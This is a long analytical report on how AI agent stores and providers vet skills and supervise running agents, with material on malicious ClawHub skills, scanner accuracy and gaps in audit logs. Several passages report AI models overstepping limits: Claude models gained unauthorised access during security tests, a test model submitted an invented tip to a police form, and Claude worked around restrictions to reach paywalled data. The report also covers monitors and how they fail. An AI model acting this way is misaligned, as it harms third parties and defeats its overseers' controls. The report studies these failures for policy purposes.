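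AliExpress called the €550 million fine "disproportionate" and said it had invested heavily in safety (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). It planned to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). The site has nearly 200 million users in the EU, so the fine comes to less than €3 per user. AliExpress had until 20 October to submit a plan to fix the problems, so the Commission should decide on it around 20 December.

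Marketplaces also earn money from their sellers, so these cases don't show whether harms stay up because review costs too much or because the platform wants to keep selling. Stores for browser extensions, which are small programs that add functions to a web browser, come closer to separating the two explanations. Google, for example, charges developers $5 to register with its Chrome Web Store and takes no commission. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Sheryl Hsu, Manda Tran and Aurore Fass, 2024) found that extensions containing malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days and those with vulnerable code for an average of 1,248 days. One malicious extension stayed for eight and a half years.

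Those averages include time when Google may not have known about the problem. But half of the extensions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities were still in the store, and still vulnerable, two years after the disclosure. Google is very unlikely to have left them there to protect its income from them. It may have judged that pressing their developers for fixes was not worth the work, or that removing a popular extension would annoy its users.

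Researchers estimated that malicious extensions reached about 280 million users between July 2020 and February 2023. Google responded that less than 1% of installations from its store in 2024 included malware. Both figures can be right, because the store is so large that even a tiny share of its installations is a large number.

Later cases show why checking an extension once is not enough. In December 2025 the security firm Koi described a group that had run harmless extensions for years before using updates to make some of them malicious. The group's extensions had reached 4.3 million Chrome and Microsoft Edge users, and one had carried Google's "Featured" badge. Koi also found that Urban VPN Proxy, a featured extension with more than 6 million users, had begun collecting users' conversations with AI chatbots after an update in July 2025.

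Skills for agents have the same economics, and attackers have already placed malicious ones in agent stores. Suppose a store lists 10,000 free skills and each changes once a month. If reviewing an update takes two hours, the store needs about 125 full-time reviewers but has no revenue from the skills to pay for them. It will probably automate most of the work and send only suspicious changes to people. A provider that earns a large commission from a shopping agent can afford to inspect the agent much more closely, but also has more to lose by removing it.

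### Victims who are not customers

A platform has less reason to protect people who do not pay it, and Meta gets its money from advertisers rather than users. In 2022, when Meta had too few staff working on scams, it told them to concentrate on fraudsters who posed as celebrities or major brands. According to one document, such scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. Ordinary users, such as a pensioner who lost money to a fake investment firm, had no comparable influence.

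Meta was also slow to help users when it earned nothing directly from the fraud. In 2023, its safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Meta then aimed to dismiss no more than 75%. These scams involved no paid ads, so advertising revenue cannot be the main explanation. Review costs and users' weak bargaining power are both plausible explanations, but the documents do not show which mattered more.

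One victim was a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force whose account was hijacked to advertise a cryptocurrency scheme. She estimated that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports. By the time Meta took the account down, a former colleague had lost C$40,000 and at least four others had lost money.

Banks bear some of these losses too. A British regulator found that Meta's products played a part in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, and British payment firms must now reimburse many victims. Meta can therefore save money on supervision while others pay for the resulting losses. Similarly, makers of genuine products lose sales to counterfeits on AliExpress, while the marketplace earns money from the counterfeit sellers.

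Some agents will harm outsiders while pleasing their users. For example, an agent might reserve tables at five restaurants and cancel four of the bookings an hour before dinner. The user gets the restaurant she wants, and the provider keeps a satisfied subscriber. The other four restaurants lose business, but they have no account with the provider and may not know which agent made the booking. An agent that invents complaints to get refunds is a more serious case of the same problem. Neither harm would show up in the provider's customer ratings.

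### Why platforms still act

Large platforms would miss many harms even with perfect incentives. If a company screens 10 million new ads a day, 1% of them are fraudulent and it catches 99% of those, it still lets through 1,000 fraudulent ads a day. A long list of scams is therefore weak evidence of indifference. The evidence is stronger when a company treats a fraudster leniently because he spends a lot, or ignores a harm that its own staff have confirmed.

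Meta also did a good deal to fight scams. Stone said that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025 by early November, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The number of removals doesn't show how much scam advertising remained, and users may stop reporting if nobody answers. Meta planned to reduce the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. Under that plan, the share in 2027 would still be more than half of what it was in 2024.

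Google is in the same business as Meta and has the same protection under Section 230, but it announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. An internal Meta review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. The comparison suggests that neither legal immunity nor the volume of ads forces a company to tolerate as much fraud as Meta did. Google's weaker record with browser extensions suggests that a company's diligence can vary between its products.

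Fraud losses can also make a company careful without a regulator's order. When a thief uses a stolen card, the bank or the retailer usually bears the loss, so both have reason to block suspicious payments. An agent provider would face similar pressure if retailers began refusing its agents, or if Visa cancelled the registration that lets them pay by card. Losing that registration would stop honest purchases as well as fraudulent ones, so the provider could lose far more than it earns in commission on a few bad sales.

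## How well do agent stores check what they list?

Agent stores have approved many products that broke the stores' rules. The worst known case is ClawHub, a store for skills, where about one listing in eight was malicious in early February 2026. ClawHub has since added several automated scanners. But malicious skills are rare in a large store, so even a good scanner flags far more harmless skills than malicious ones. Checks done at listing also miss later changes.

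### Voice apps that broke the rules

The first good test of such a store involved voice apps for smart speakers, which Amazon and Google required outside developers to submit for certification before the public could use them. Between April 2019 and July 2020, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, submitted 615 apps that deliberately broke the companies' rules, including those on hate speech, advertising and personal data.

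Amazon certified all 234 of the apps it received. Google certified 148 of 381, or 39%. It was stricter with apps for children, certifying 24% of those and 52% of the rest.

Amazon's 100% approval rate includes 41 apps that it first rejected and the researchers then changed and resubmitted. It passed the other 193, or 82% of the total, at the first attempt, and that figure is a better guide for a less persistent developer. But the researchers had made the apps easy to catch. Apps with the riskiest content included a spoken warning that they broke the rules for testing purposes, and Amazon still approved them. It also approved 20 apps that one account had submitted within ten minutes, each breaking a different rule.

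Amazon relied heavily on a form in which developers described their own apps. When a children's app asked for the user's full name during certification, Amazon's testers or software gave full names, and Amazon approved the app. Decisions also varied between attempts. Amazon twice rejected an app containing hate speech, for a different reason each time, then certified it on the third attempt with the same content. After seeing the results, Amazon told the researchers that it had added further checks.

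Most developers do not set out to break the rules, so the apps that people could install broke them less often. Young, Liao and colleagues tested 54,055 Alexa apps and 5,583 Google ones for their 2022 paper *SkillDetective*. About 11% of the Alexa apps broke at least one rule, compared with 3% of Google's.

Google's stricter review may also have kept out harmless apps. In July 2020 Google's section for children held only 114 apps, against 3,401 on Alexa, and Cheng and colleagues think certification may be one reason for the difference. Their test could not show whether harmless apps were kept out, because every app they submitted broke a rule.

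Voice apps were also hard to inspect because their code ran on the developer's server. Certifiers could talk to an app but not read its code. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that this design made certification seem intractable, but finds that Amazon and Google could have done more with the methods they had.

### The GPT Store

OpenAI's GPT Store, which opened in January 2024, had similar trouble. It listed GPTs, which were versions of ChatGPT customised by users. Some could exchange data with outside services through connections called Actions. *Data Exposure from LLM Apps* (Jaff, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found Actions that collected passwords and other information that OpenAI had prohibited them from collecting. Only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies.

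In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 GPTs from three categories: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. They found signs that 58.7% broke OpenAI's policies, though that figure does not cover the rest of the store. They traced most of the violations to the underlying model, which behaved the same way without customisation, so a stricter review of individual GPTs would not have fixed the cause.

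Both studies are out of date because they predate OpenAI's current plugin store and its review process. The store scans developers' servers daily, which addresses one weakness of the Alexa process, but OpenAI still relies on developers to label their own tools. Measuring how often reviewers notice wrong labels would require a test like Cheng's, with deliberately mislabelled plugins.

### ClawHub's first weeks

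OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, messages and calendars. ClawHub is its official store for skills. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, anyone whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least a week old could publish there in early 2026. Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January. Four days later, seven attackers published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account.

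Koi (2026), one of the security firms that had investigated browser extensions, disclosed the attack on 1 February. Its researcher Oren Yomtov had used his own OpenClaw agent to help check all 2,857 skills on ClawHub, which the store itself had not done. He found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 appeared to belong to one campaign. They posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube utilities, and most tried to install software that steals passwords.

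Later counts are higher, but they measure different things. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 12% to less than 8%. Antiy counted 1,184 by 5 February because it included packages that ClawHub had since removed. Bitdefender, another security firm, estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks.

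Two of the 12 accounts in Antiy's count had published 1,067 of the 1,184 packages. A few prolific senders also caused much of the trouble with copyright complaints. A daily limit on how many skills each new account could publish would have slowed the attack considerably without anyone having to read a skill, although the attackers could have registered more accounts.

ClawHub removed most of the malicious packages within days. On 5 February, 60 packages from one account were still available, and people or their agents had downloaded them 14,285 times. A download does not prove that anyone ran the package, so the number of victims is unknown.

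### Reports, scans and a growing catalogue

ClawHub's first remedy was a button for reporting skills. The store automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. This was quick, but three people working together could also hide a competitor's skill. Antiy called the measure necessary but far from sufficient and recommended automated analysis with a dedicated response team.

In February, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, would automatically scan every skill, using a language model to summarise what the skill actually did. ClawHub approved a skill automatically if the result was benign, attached a warning if it was suspicious, and blocked downloads if it was malicious. It repeated the scan daily. OpenClaw cautioned that a skill with a clean scan could still be unsafe.

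ClawHub now checks skills for more than known malware. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* explains that ClawHub's scanner, ClawScan, uses the findings of two other scanners and compares what a skill claims to do with the access it requests. A skill that tidies a shopping list, for example, has no good reason to ask for a payment method. The best result, "Pass", means only that the audit found no visible issue above low risk.

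Developers have some protection against mistakes. Under OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, if ClawHub blocks a skill as malicious, its developer can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. Moderators can lift a hold if they confirm a false positive. But accounts that repeatedly look abusive automatically receive a warning and may then automatically lose their publishing rights, so accurate scans matter more.

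ClawHub's catalogue grew faster than people could inspect it. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports 33,399 listings on 20 March and 65,175 on 22 June. Users were not checking the listings either. About 78% of the June listings had no stars or comments, although 85% of the skills that the researchers could read contained signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or using the internet.

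By mid-July, 1,601 of the June listings, or about 2.5%, had disappeared. Some developers may have withdrawn their own skills, so we can't tell from this count how many ClawHub removed. The count also excludes any malicious skill that appeared and disappeared between the two dates.

ClawHub was using three scanners in June, and they often gave conflicting results. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had assessed, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. Xiong and Zhang then had two reviewers with software security experience judge a sample of 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The scanner based on a language model had flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, VirusTotal 25% and a rule-based scanner 22%. About 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also needed attention.

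The judges flagged any definite concern that a person should review, including risks to privacy or money. A flagged skill was therefore not necessarily malicious, and these rates are not miss rates for malware. The sample also came from only 276 skills, whose files exactly matched an archived copy from March. Still, the results are strong evidence that a clean scan doesn't prove a person would find nothing wrong.

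Malicious skills continued to reach ClawHub even after it had scanned its listings for months. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported new ones, including two programs that steal data from Macs. SkillsMP, a catalogue that indexes more than four million skill files, has no scanner, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

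### How accurate are the detectors?

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Public stores were using four of the detectors, and independent developers made the other two. One of the independent detectors, skill-vetter, had the best overall result. It missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

Cisco's skill-scanner was the best detector in use at a store, missing 4.9% of malicious skills but flagging 17.8% of harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based scanner flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of malicious ones, so it would be nearly useless without the other scanners ClawHub runs alongside it.

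False alarms often concerned normal behaviour. Over a third of the mistaken findings that the researchers examined involved access to login details or to files and settings on the user's computer. One detector blocked a skill that makes phone calls to confirm appointments, because the skill sent an access key to the company that had issued it. Consumer agents can hardly avoid such behaviour, since booking a table or buying a kettle usually requires signing in somewhere.

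When the detectors that used language models missed a malicious skill, they had usually noticed the malicious behaviour but dismissed it or rated it as too minor. Some dismissals depended on what counts as a security problem. For example, skill-vetter classed one skill's instructions to favour a particular vendor in evaluations as a quality issue. The shopping agent with the hidden commission could easily pass for the same reason. A store that wants to catch unfair steering would need a separate test for it.

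The results were also unstable. Yang and colleagues ran several detectors three times each on skills that other researchers had collected from public stores and originally labelled malicious. In the hardest set, skill-vetter gave different verdicts across the runs for a third of the skills, and Tencent's detector did so for 64%. A developer could have a skill blocked one day and approved the next without changing it, much as happened with Alexa.

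Better instructions can reduce both kinds of error. The researchers rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address the mistakes they had found. In a test of 150 harmless and 150 malicious skills using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 and misses from about 11 to 6. But performance depended heavily on the skills tested. The original version of skill-vetter, with the same model that had achieved the 7.0% miss rate, missed about 109 of 154 malicious skills from another benchmark. The 7.0% is therefore better treated as a good result than as a typical one.

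### Why most flagged skills are harmless

The usefulness of a detector with a 7.0% miss rate still depends on how common malicious skills are. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 627. If skill-vetter scanned that collection as accurately as it did in the main test, it would catch 93% of the 157 malicious skills, or about 146, but it would also flag 6.3% of the 98,223 harmless ones, or about 6,188.

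The table compares this with ClawHub as Koi found it in early February, when malicious skills were much more common.

| Skills scanned | Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Malicious share of flagged skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub: 341 of 2,857 malicious | skill-vetter | 317 | 159 | 67% |
| Liu's collection: 157 of 98,380 malicious | skill-vetter | 146 | 6,188 | 2.3% |
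| Liu's collection: 157 of 98,380 malicious | skill-scanner | 149 | 17,484 | 0.8% |

About two-thirds of the skills the same detector flagged on ClawHub would be malicious, compared with only about one in 43 in the larger collection. Switching to Cisco's detector in the larger collection would catch three more malicious skills but raise more than 11,000 extra false alarms. As a store drives attackers away, a growing share of the skills it blocks will be harmless unless its detector also improves.

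Blocking every flagged skill in Liu's collection would make sense only if a malicious skill did more than 42 times as much damage as the loss of a harmless one. That is plausible for a malicious skill that steals passwords, particularly if the harmless skill has few users, but much less plausible if thousands of people rely on the harmless skill to pay bills.

A store could instead have people check the flagged skills. At two hours each, the 6,334 skills that skill-vetter would flag would take about 12,700 hours, or a year's work for seven people. The scan itself adds little to the expense. Yang and colleagues put skill-vetter's cost at about a tenth of a cent per skill, so scanning 85,000 skills would cost about $100.

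If a second detector were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, running it on the flagged skills would cut the false alarms from 6,188 to about 390 but miss another 10 malicious skills. In practice, the gain would be smaller because different detectors tend to wrongly flag the same things, such as access to login details. They can also miss the same malicious skills. Zahn reported in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that a fake coding skill that installs a password stealer was still on the skills.sh store in late November 2026 after passing three security scans.

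The real numbers could be better or worse than these. Yang and colleagues rechecked Liu's 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious, which would make true alarms rarer still. The false-alarm rate may also be higher among ordinary listings than in the test. Nvidia's detector, SkillSpector, flagged between 7% and 22% of harmless skills in the test, depending on its settings. On ClawHub, it recommended against installing 45.8% of all skills. Unless a very large share of the store is dangerous, many of those recommendations must be wrong. ClawHub is right not to treat them as final verdicts, since users would soon ignore a warning on nearly half of all skills.

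### Changes and combinations

A check at listing covers only one version of a skill. Cheng and colleagues pointed out that Amazon and Google let voice-app developers change their server code at any time without a new certification. An app could therefore start asking children for their surnames the day after it passed. Harmful browser extensions have exploited the same gap through updates.

Attackers now use skills too. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported findings by the security firm Zenity that attackers had copied existing skills and later added code to steal login details. One family of these skills reached 1.7 million downloads. Some of those downloads may have come before the harmful code was added, but people who had installed a clean version had no obvious reason to check it again.

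Scanning every new version narrows the gap, and ClawHub's daily scans were a reasonable response. But each round produces new false alarms, and a scan of the stored package cannot show what the developer's own server will do next month. Removing a listing also leaves existing copies in place. After the account behind the fake coding skills had gone, 487 public collections of code still contained the malicious files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). Most were copies made by other people.

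Some harms arise only when an agent combines skills. Suppose one skill reads a user's past orders to suggest presents, and another publishes her wish list on a web page for her family. Each works as described, and a reviewer could reasonably approve both. But an agent that uses them together may publish her home address from the orders along with the list. Jaff and colleagues found a similar problem in the GPT Store, where Actions in the same GPT could be exposed to up to 9.5 times as much data as they would have received separately.

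A store cannot test every combination of its listings. ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June could form about 2.1 billion pairs, before counting larger groups. Hardly any of those pairs will be installed on the same agent, so checking only the combinations people install would be more practical, but the store would need information from the agent itself to do this.

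## Can a platform judge what an agent does once it is running?

An agent provider can easily tell whether a purchase broke a spending limit, but often not whether the agent bought the right thing, since that depends on what the user wanted and on what happened at other companies. The provider usually has the fullest record of an agent's actions, but the record helps only if someone examines it in time. An agent that runs on its user's computer may have no provider.

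### Why an act is harder to judge than a post

A moderator who reviews a Facebook comment sees the same words as every other reader. She may need context to tell a joke from a threat, but most of the evidence is in the comment. The comment normally stays up until she decides, and deleting it stops anyone else from reading it.

A £38 payment to a retailer gives a platform very little evidence of whether the agent acted properly. The payment is correct if the user asked for a kettle under £40, a mistake if she asked only for a comparison, and theft if a hidden instruction in a skill triggered it. Few people besides the user will know about the payment, and she may notice it only when a parcel arrives. By then the order is on the retailer's system, where the agent provider cannot delete it.

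The user's instructions may not help the platform much either. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine someone who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The request was lawful, and nothing in it suggests that the user wanted the copying. They argue that the agent's independence can shield the user and the companies behind the agent from liability under existing American law. A platform would have similar trouble deciding what a general request permits. Someone who asks for the best deal on a kettle has presumably allowed the agent to try discount codes, but it is less clear whether she has allowed it to open a shop account in her name.

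Some failures also build up over many steps. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. By the end of the month the machine had lost money. In a later trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices, the agent lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A monitor could easily flag the free console but would have more trouble with the discounts, because shops give discounts all the time and each one may look reasonable on its own.

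### Who could reconstruct a wrong purchase?

Suppose the shopping agent buys a kettle that arrives with a continental plug. The model may have misread the product page, the retailer may have described the kettle wrongly, or the discount skill may have steered the agent to that listing. The evidence is spread across several companies.

| Who | Record of the purchase | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
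| Agent provider | The request, the pages the agent read, the skill's replies and each click | Why the skill's server replied as it did |
| The two developers | Their own instructions to the model, and anything the agent sent to their server | What the discount skill did |
| Skill's author | Requests that reached the author's server | Why the agent followed the skill's suggestion |
| Agent store | The approved version of the skill, and complaints about it | How the skill behaved during this purchase |
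| Retailer | The visit, the order and the current product page | What the user asked for |
| Card network | The merchant, the amount and sometimes the user's instruction | Which kettle the agent ordered |

The most useful evidence is the provider's copy of the product page. The retailer made the mistake if that copy lists a British plug, and the agent did if it lists a continental one. The retailer's current page cannot settle the question because the retailer may have corrected it since.

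But the provider may no longer have its copy. Chan and colleagues mention a "no-logging" arrangement that Google offered to business customers, under which it kept records for only 72 hours. A provider that kept records no longer than that would have lost the evidence of a Monday purchase before the kettle arrived on Friday.

Even if all the records survive, no company in the table has an obvious reason to combine them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the companies that make models, those that build systems and those that deploy them. They doubt that requiring one company to inform the next solves the problem. The user will probably return the kettle, which is sensible for £38, but then the provider may never learn that its agent misreads plug types.

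### Prompts and spending limits

A permission prompt creates direct evidence of what the user wanted. If she approved a screen that showed the kettle, the price and the plug, she can hardly blame the agent for the plug. The prompt reduces her privacy very little, since the provider already had those details and only has to keep her answer. A screen that showed only "kettle, £38" is much weaker evidence, although the provider might still cite her approval in a dispute.

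Confirmation prompts become less useful as they multiply. Buying one kettle may take 30 steps, and a user who must approve them all will probably stop reading after the first few. Some products skip most of the prompts. Mukherjee and Chang cite Google's documentation for a developer tool whose sub-agents (agents started by another agent) can act without individual confirmation. A reasonable compromise is to ask before steps that nobody can undo, such as sending an address. But prompts do little for outsiders such as restaurants, because a user who has her agent book tables at five of them and plans to cancel four will approve every booking.

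Once a user has set spending limits, she doesn't need to monitor them. The limits show only that an agent tried to exceed an amount, and the card network already has the amount and the merchant. A limit of £40 per purchase would still let the agent buy ten kettles in separate purchases, so the user also needs a limit on total spending.

To catch an agent buying the wrong item, a card network would need to know what the user asked for. Mastercard's record of what the cardholder authorised is a step in that direction, but it reduces the cardholder's privacy. The network learns from an ordinary payment that she spent £12 at a chemist, but it learns far more from an instruction to buy a pregnancy test by tomorrow.

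### Logs and monitors

Action logs reveal the most about what an agent does, but they also intrude the most on users' privacy. The log of a kettle purchase may contain the user's address, her shop account and anything else the agent read during the purchase. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents act for people in most parts of life, information about the agents is also information about the people. Governments or providers could then use it for surveillance.

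They suggest giving investigators only the detail they need: totals, records without names, or, if there is a compelling reason, records that identify a user. Someone investigating the hidden commission needs totals, such as each retailer's share of purchases and the prices users paid, but no names. Investigating the wrong plug requires one user's log, which she can agree to release. The commission may show up only after months, though, so the provider would have to keep some data for much longer than 72 hours.

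An automated monitor checks each step as it happens and need not store anything afterwards. It still reads everything the agent does. Storing less leaves less for a thief to steal, but also less for anyone who has to reconstruct a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor the company uses in its own tests. If a model aggressively tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

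That response would be too drastic for most consumer errands because of false alarms. If an agent takes 30 steps per purchase and the monitor wrongly stops one harmless step in 1,000, it would interrupt about 3% of purchases. A provider that handled a million purchases a day would have about 30,000 interruptions, too many for staff to review. They would be only a small nuisance if each user could confirm the step and carry on.

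A provider can see some problems only by looking at many agents together. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that each move data or money in an ordinary way but overload a system when many do it at once. A monitor that checks agents one at a time would miss this, but one that compares them has to combine information about many users.

It is hard to find every incident by searching old logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, while collecting records for the independent evaluator METR, it found transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

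Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. A provider can search hundreds of millions of logs by machine, but it has to know which logs to include and what to look for. Searching consumers' logs on that scale would also mean reading a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong.

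### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, by having it invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. No consumer was involved. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The model used the form to submit an invented sighting of someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description.

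Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it only when the company told them on 7 October, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic had taken 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

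Anthropic had run the test itself, had the logs and had no customer's privacy to protect. A provider of consumer agents would usually be in a weaker position to judge what an agent did. The police also had a record, but apparently nothing in it identified the sender as an AI system. The spam filter happened to prevent any harm to the investigation, though it was not designed to detect false witnesses.

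The instructions contributed to the failure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its instructions forbade logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor enforcing this list could easily have let the tip through, because it would have had to judge whether a polite, false paragraph counted as destructive.

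The false tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Those cases should be easier for a monitor to judge, because the restriction marks the boundary. Anthropic assessed the real-world impact of all the cases it had found as minimal.

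We can't infer from a single case how quickly providers usually detect mistakes. A consumer might notice an unwanted purchase much sooner, because it costs her money, but she would have little reason to check a form that her agent had sent to a stranger. Anthropic also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. A consumer provider could hardly do the same, because a shopping agent needs internet access to shop.

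### Agent identifiers and shared warnings

An identifier on the police form could have shown that an agent had filled it in. Chan and colleagues describe three design choices for such identifiers: which actions carry one, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent was involved. The identifier could also link to an "agent card", which might list the agent's developer, the tools it can use and its previous incidents.

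China is building a national system of agent identifiers. On 26 June 2026, its State Administration for Market Regulation released a standard for connecting agents to each other. Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that it has seven parts, including rules for creating identity codes, and aims to unify identity management for all agents. The standard is also industrial policy, because standardized components should make agents cheaper to build.

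Card networks already verify some agents, for example through payment tokens that Visa ties to a single agent. These tokens can stop an impostor, but an authorised shopping agent can still use a valid one to order the wrong kettle. Verification is more useful after a purchase, because if 500 cardholders complain about purchases by the same agent, the network can connect the complaints and ask the agent's provider to explain.

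The same connection can expose the user. If her agent showed one permanent code to a chemist, a bookshop and a clinic, they could match their records even if she had given each a different email address. A code that named only the provider would prevent most of this, but the businesses could not tell a faulty agent from the provider's other agents. For shopping, a new code for each purchase, traceable only by the provider, would protect the user better. A unified national system makes agents easier to trace across companies, so the rules on who may look up the codes matter a great deal.

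Companies can also warn each other about what they find. Anthropic published its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) partly to help other developers recognise similar misuse on their own services. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented personas to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States. Both reports concern people who misuse AI deliberately, so they wouldn't help a retailer whose customers' agents keep making mistakes, such as buying kettles with the wrong plug.

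A warning about the kettles would have to include the agent's code, the time of the purchase and a description of the fault. It could leave out the user's name and address, so it would reveal little about her unless the purchase was unusual enough to identify her. A bigger obstacle is that the provider would have to admit the fault to its competitors.

### What counts of banned accounts leave out

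Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Users appealed 398,000 of those bans (about 3.5%), and Anthropic overturned 42,000 (about 10.6% of those appealed).

The number of bans had risen sharply, with Anthropic banning 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. For that period, No AI Lockout's *Public Data*, a campaign site's collection of official figures, lists 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned bans, a success rate of about 3%. The rate in late 2024 was about 4%, based on the figures in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). These totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, reviewed appeals more generously or started banning different kinds of accounts.

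These figures are also consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as people who did, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes in six months. The real number is probably much lower, because someone who opens fake accounts in bulk has little reason to appeal. For comparison, the European Commission reports that platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Most of those platforms host posts or products, so Anthropic's lower reversal rate doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes.

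More fundamentally, the counts are a flawed measure of agent supervision because they cover accounts rather than actions. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location as one reason for a ban, alongside repeated breaches of its usage policy. The total does not separate these reasons or show how many of the accounts ran agents. A provider could block a million bad payments and report no bans, while one that banned millions of fake accounts could still miss every wrong purchase.

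OpenAI publishes less on this point. For the same six months, its *Trust & transparency* counts government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to an American child-protection centre, but gives no total for banned accounts, appeals or reversals. Users can appeal by email or through OpenAI's support service, and *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says the company "may" give a sanctioned user its reasons.

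OpenAI reports on its moderation in the EU, as the Digital Services Act requires. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can count several times, for example if the company hides it and also closes the account. Warnings appear in the same category as suspensions. The totals therefore don't show how many users lost access. The company received no orders under the Act from national authorities in 2025, so its enforcement rested on its own checks and on reports from users and other outsiders.

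Technical faults can add to the wrongful bans. A reply to rvarella in *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, acknowledged that a known fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts, but gave no number. A user whose agent was halfway through a purchase would lose the agent along with the account.

### Agents on the user's own computer

An agent on a user's computer may still send each step to a model on a company's servers. That company can see and refuse those requests, but it may not see what the agent does with the answers. If the user runs an open model on her computer instead, no outside company can log the whole task, watch it as it happens or stop it by closing her account.

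Many people would have good reasons to run an agent entirely on their own computer. If it reads their messages and medical letters, for example, they are less exposed when that data stays on the computer. But Chan and colleagues warn that a criminal could do the same to avoid detection. They argued in 2024 that companies probably ran a substantial share of agents, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. That reason is weaker for consumer agents, since a task like buying a kettle doesn't require the most capable model.

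The remaining checks are at the services where the agent acts. A bank can enforce a spending limit wherever the agent runs, and Chan and colleagues suggest that the bank could refuse agents without an identifier from a trusted provider. But a local agent can use a retailer's website as a person would and type in an ordinary card number. The retailer and the bank may then not know that an agent is involved. They could demand proof of identity before risky transactions, but human customers would also lose some privacy.

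Companies that rent out computing power could notice a customer who runs thousands of agents, but they cannot see a single agent running on a laptop at home.

Chan and colleagues also consider voluntary identifiers for people who run their own agents. Their model is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. The law could encourage people to join by making their liability for an agent's mistakes depend partly on whether they complied. This might work for honest users, but fraudsters would not join.

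The owner of a local agent can keep her own log, which may be as detailed as any provider's and would help her find out why the agent bought a kettle with the wrong plug. A retailer would have less reason to trust her log in a dispute, because she could have edited it. If a local agent sent the police a false tip, the police might have only the text of the form and a network address. No company would have test logs to search, and the owner might never find out what her agent had sent.

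## Do platforms use supervision to shut out rivals or shape the rules?

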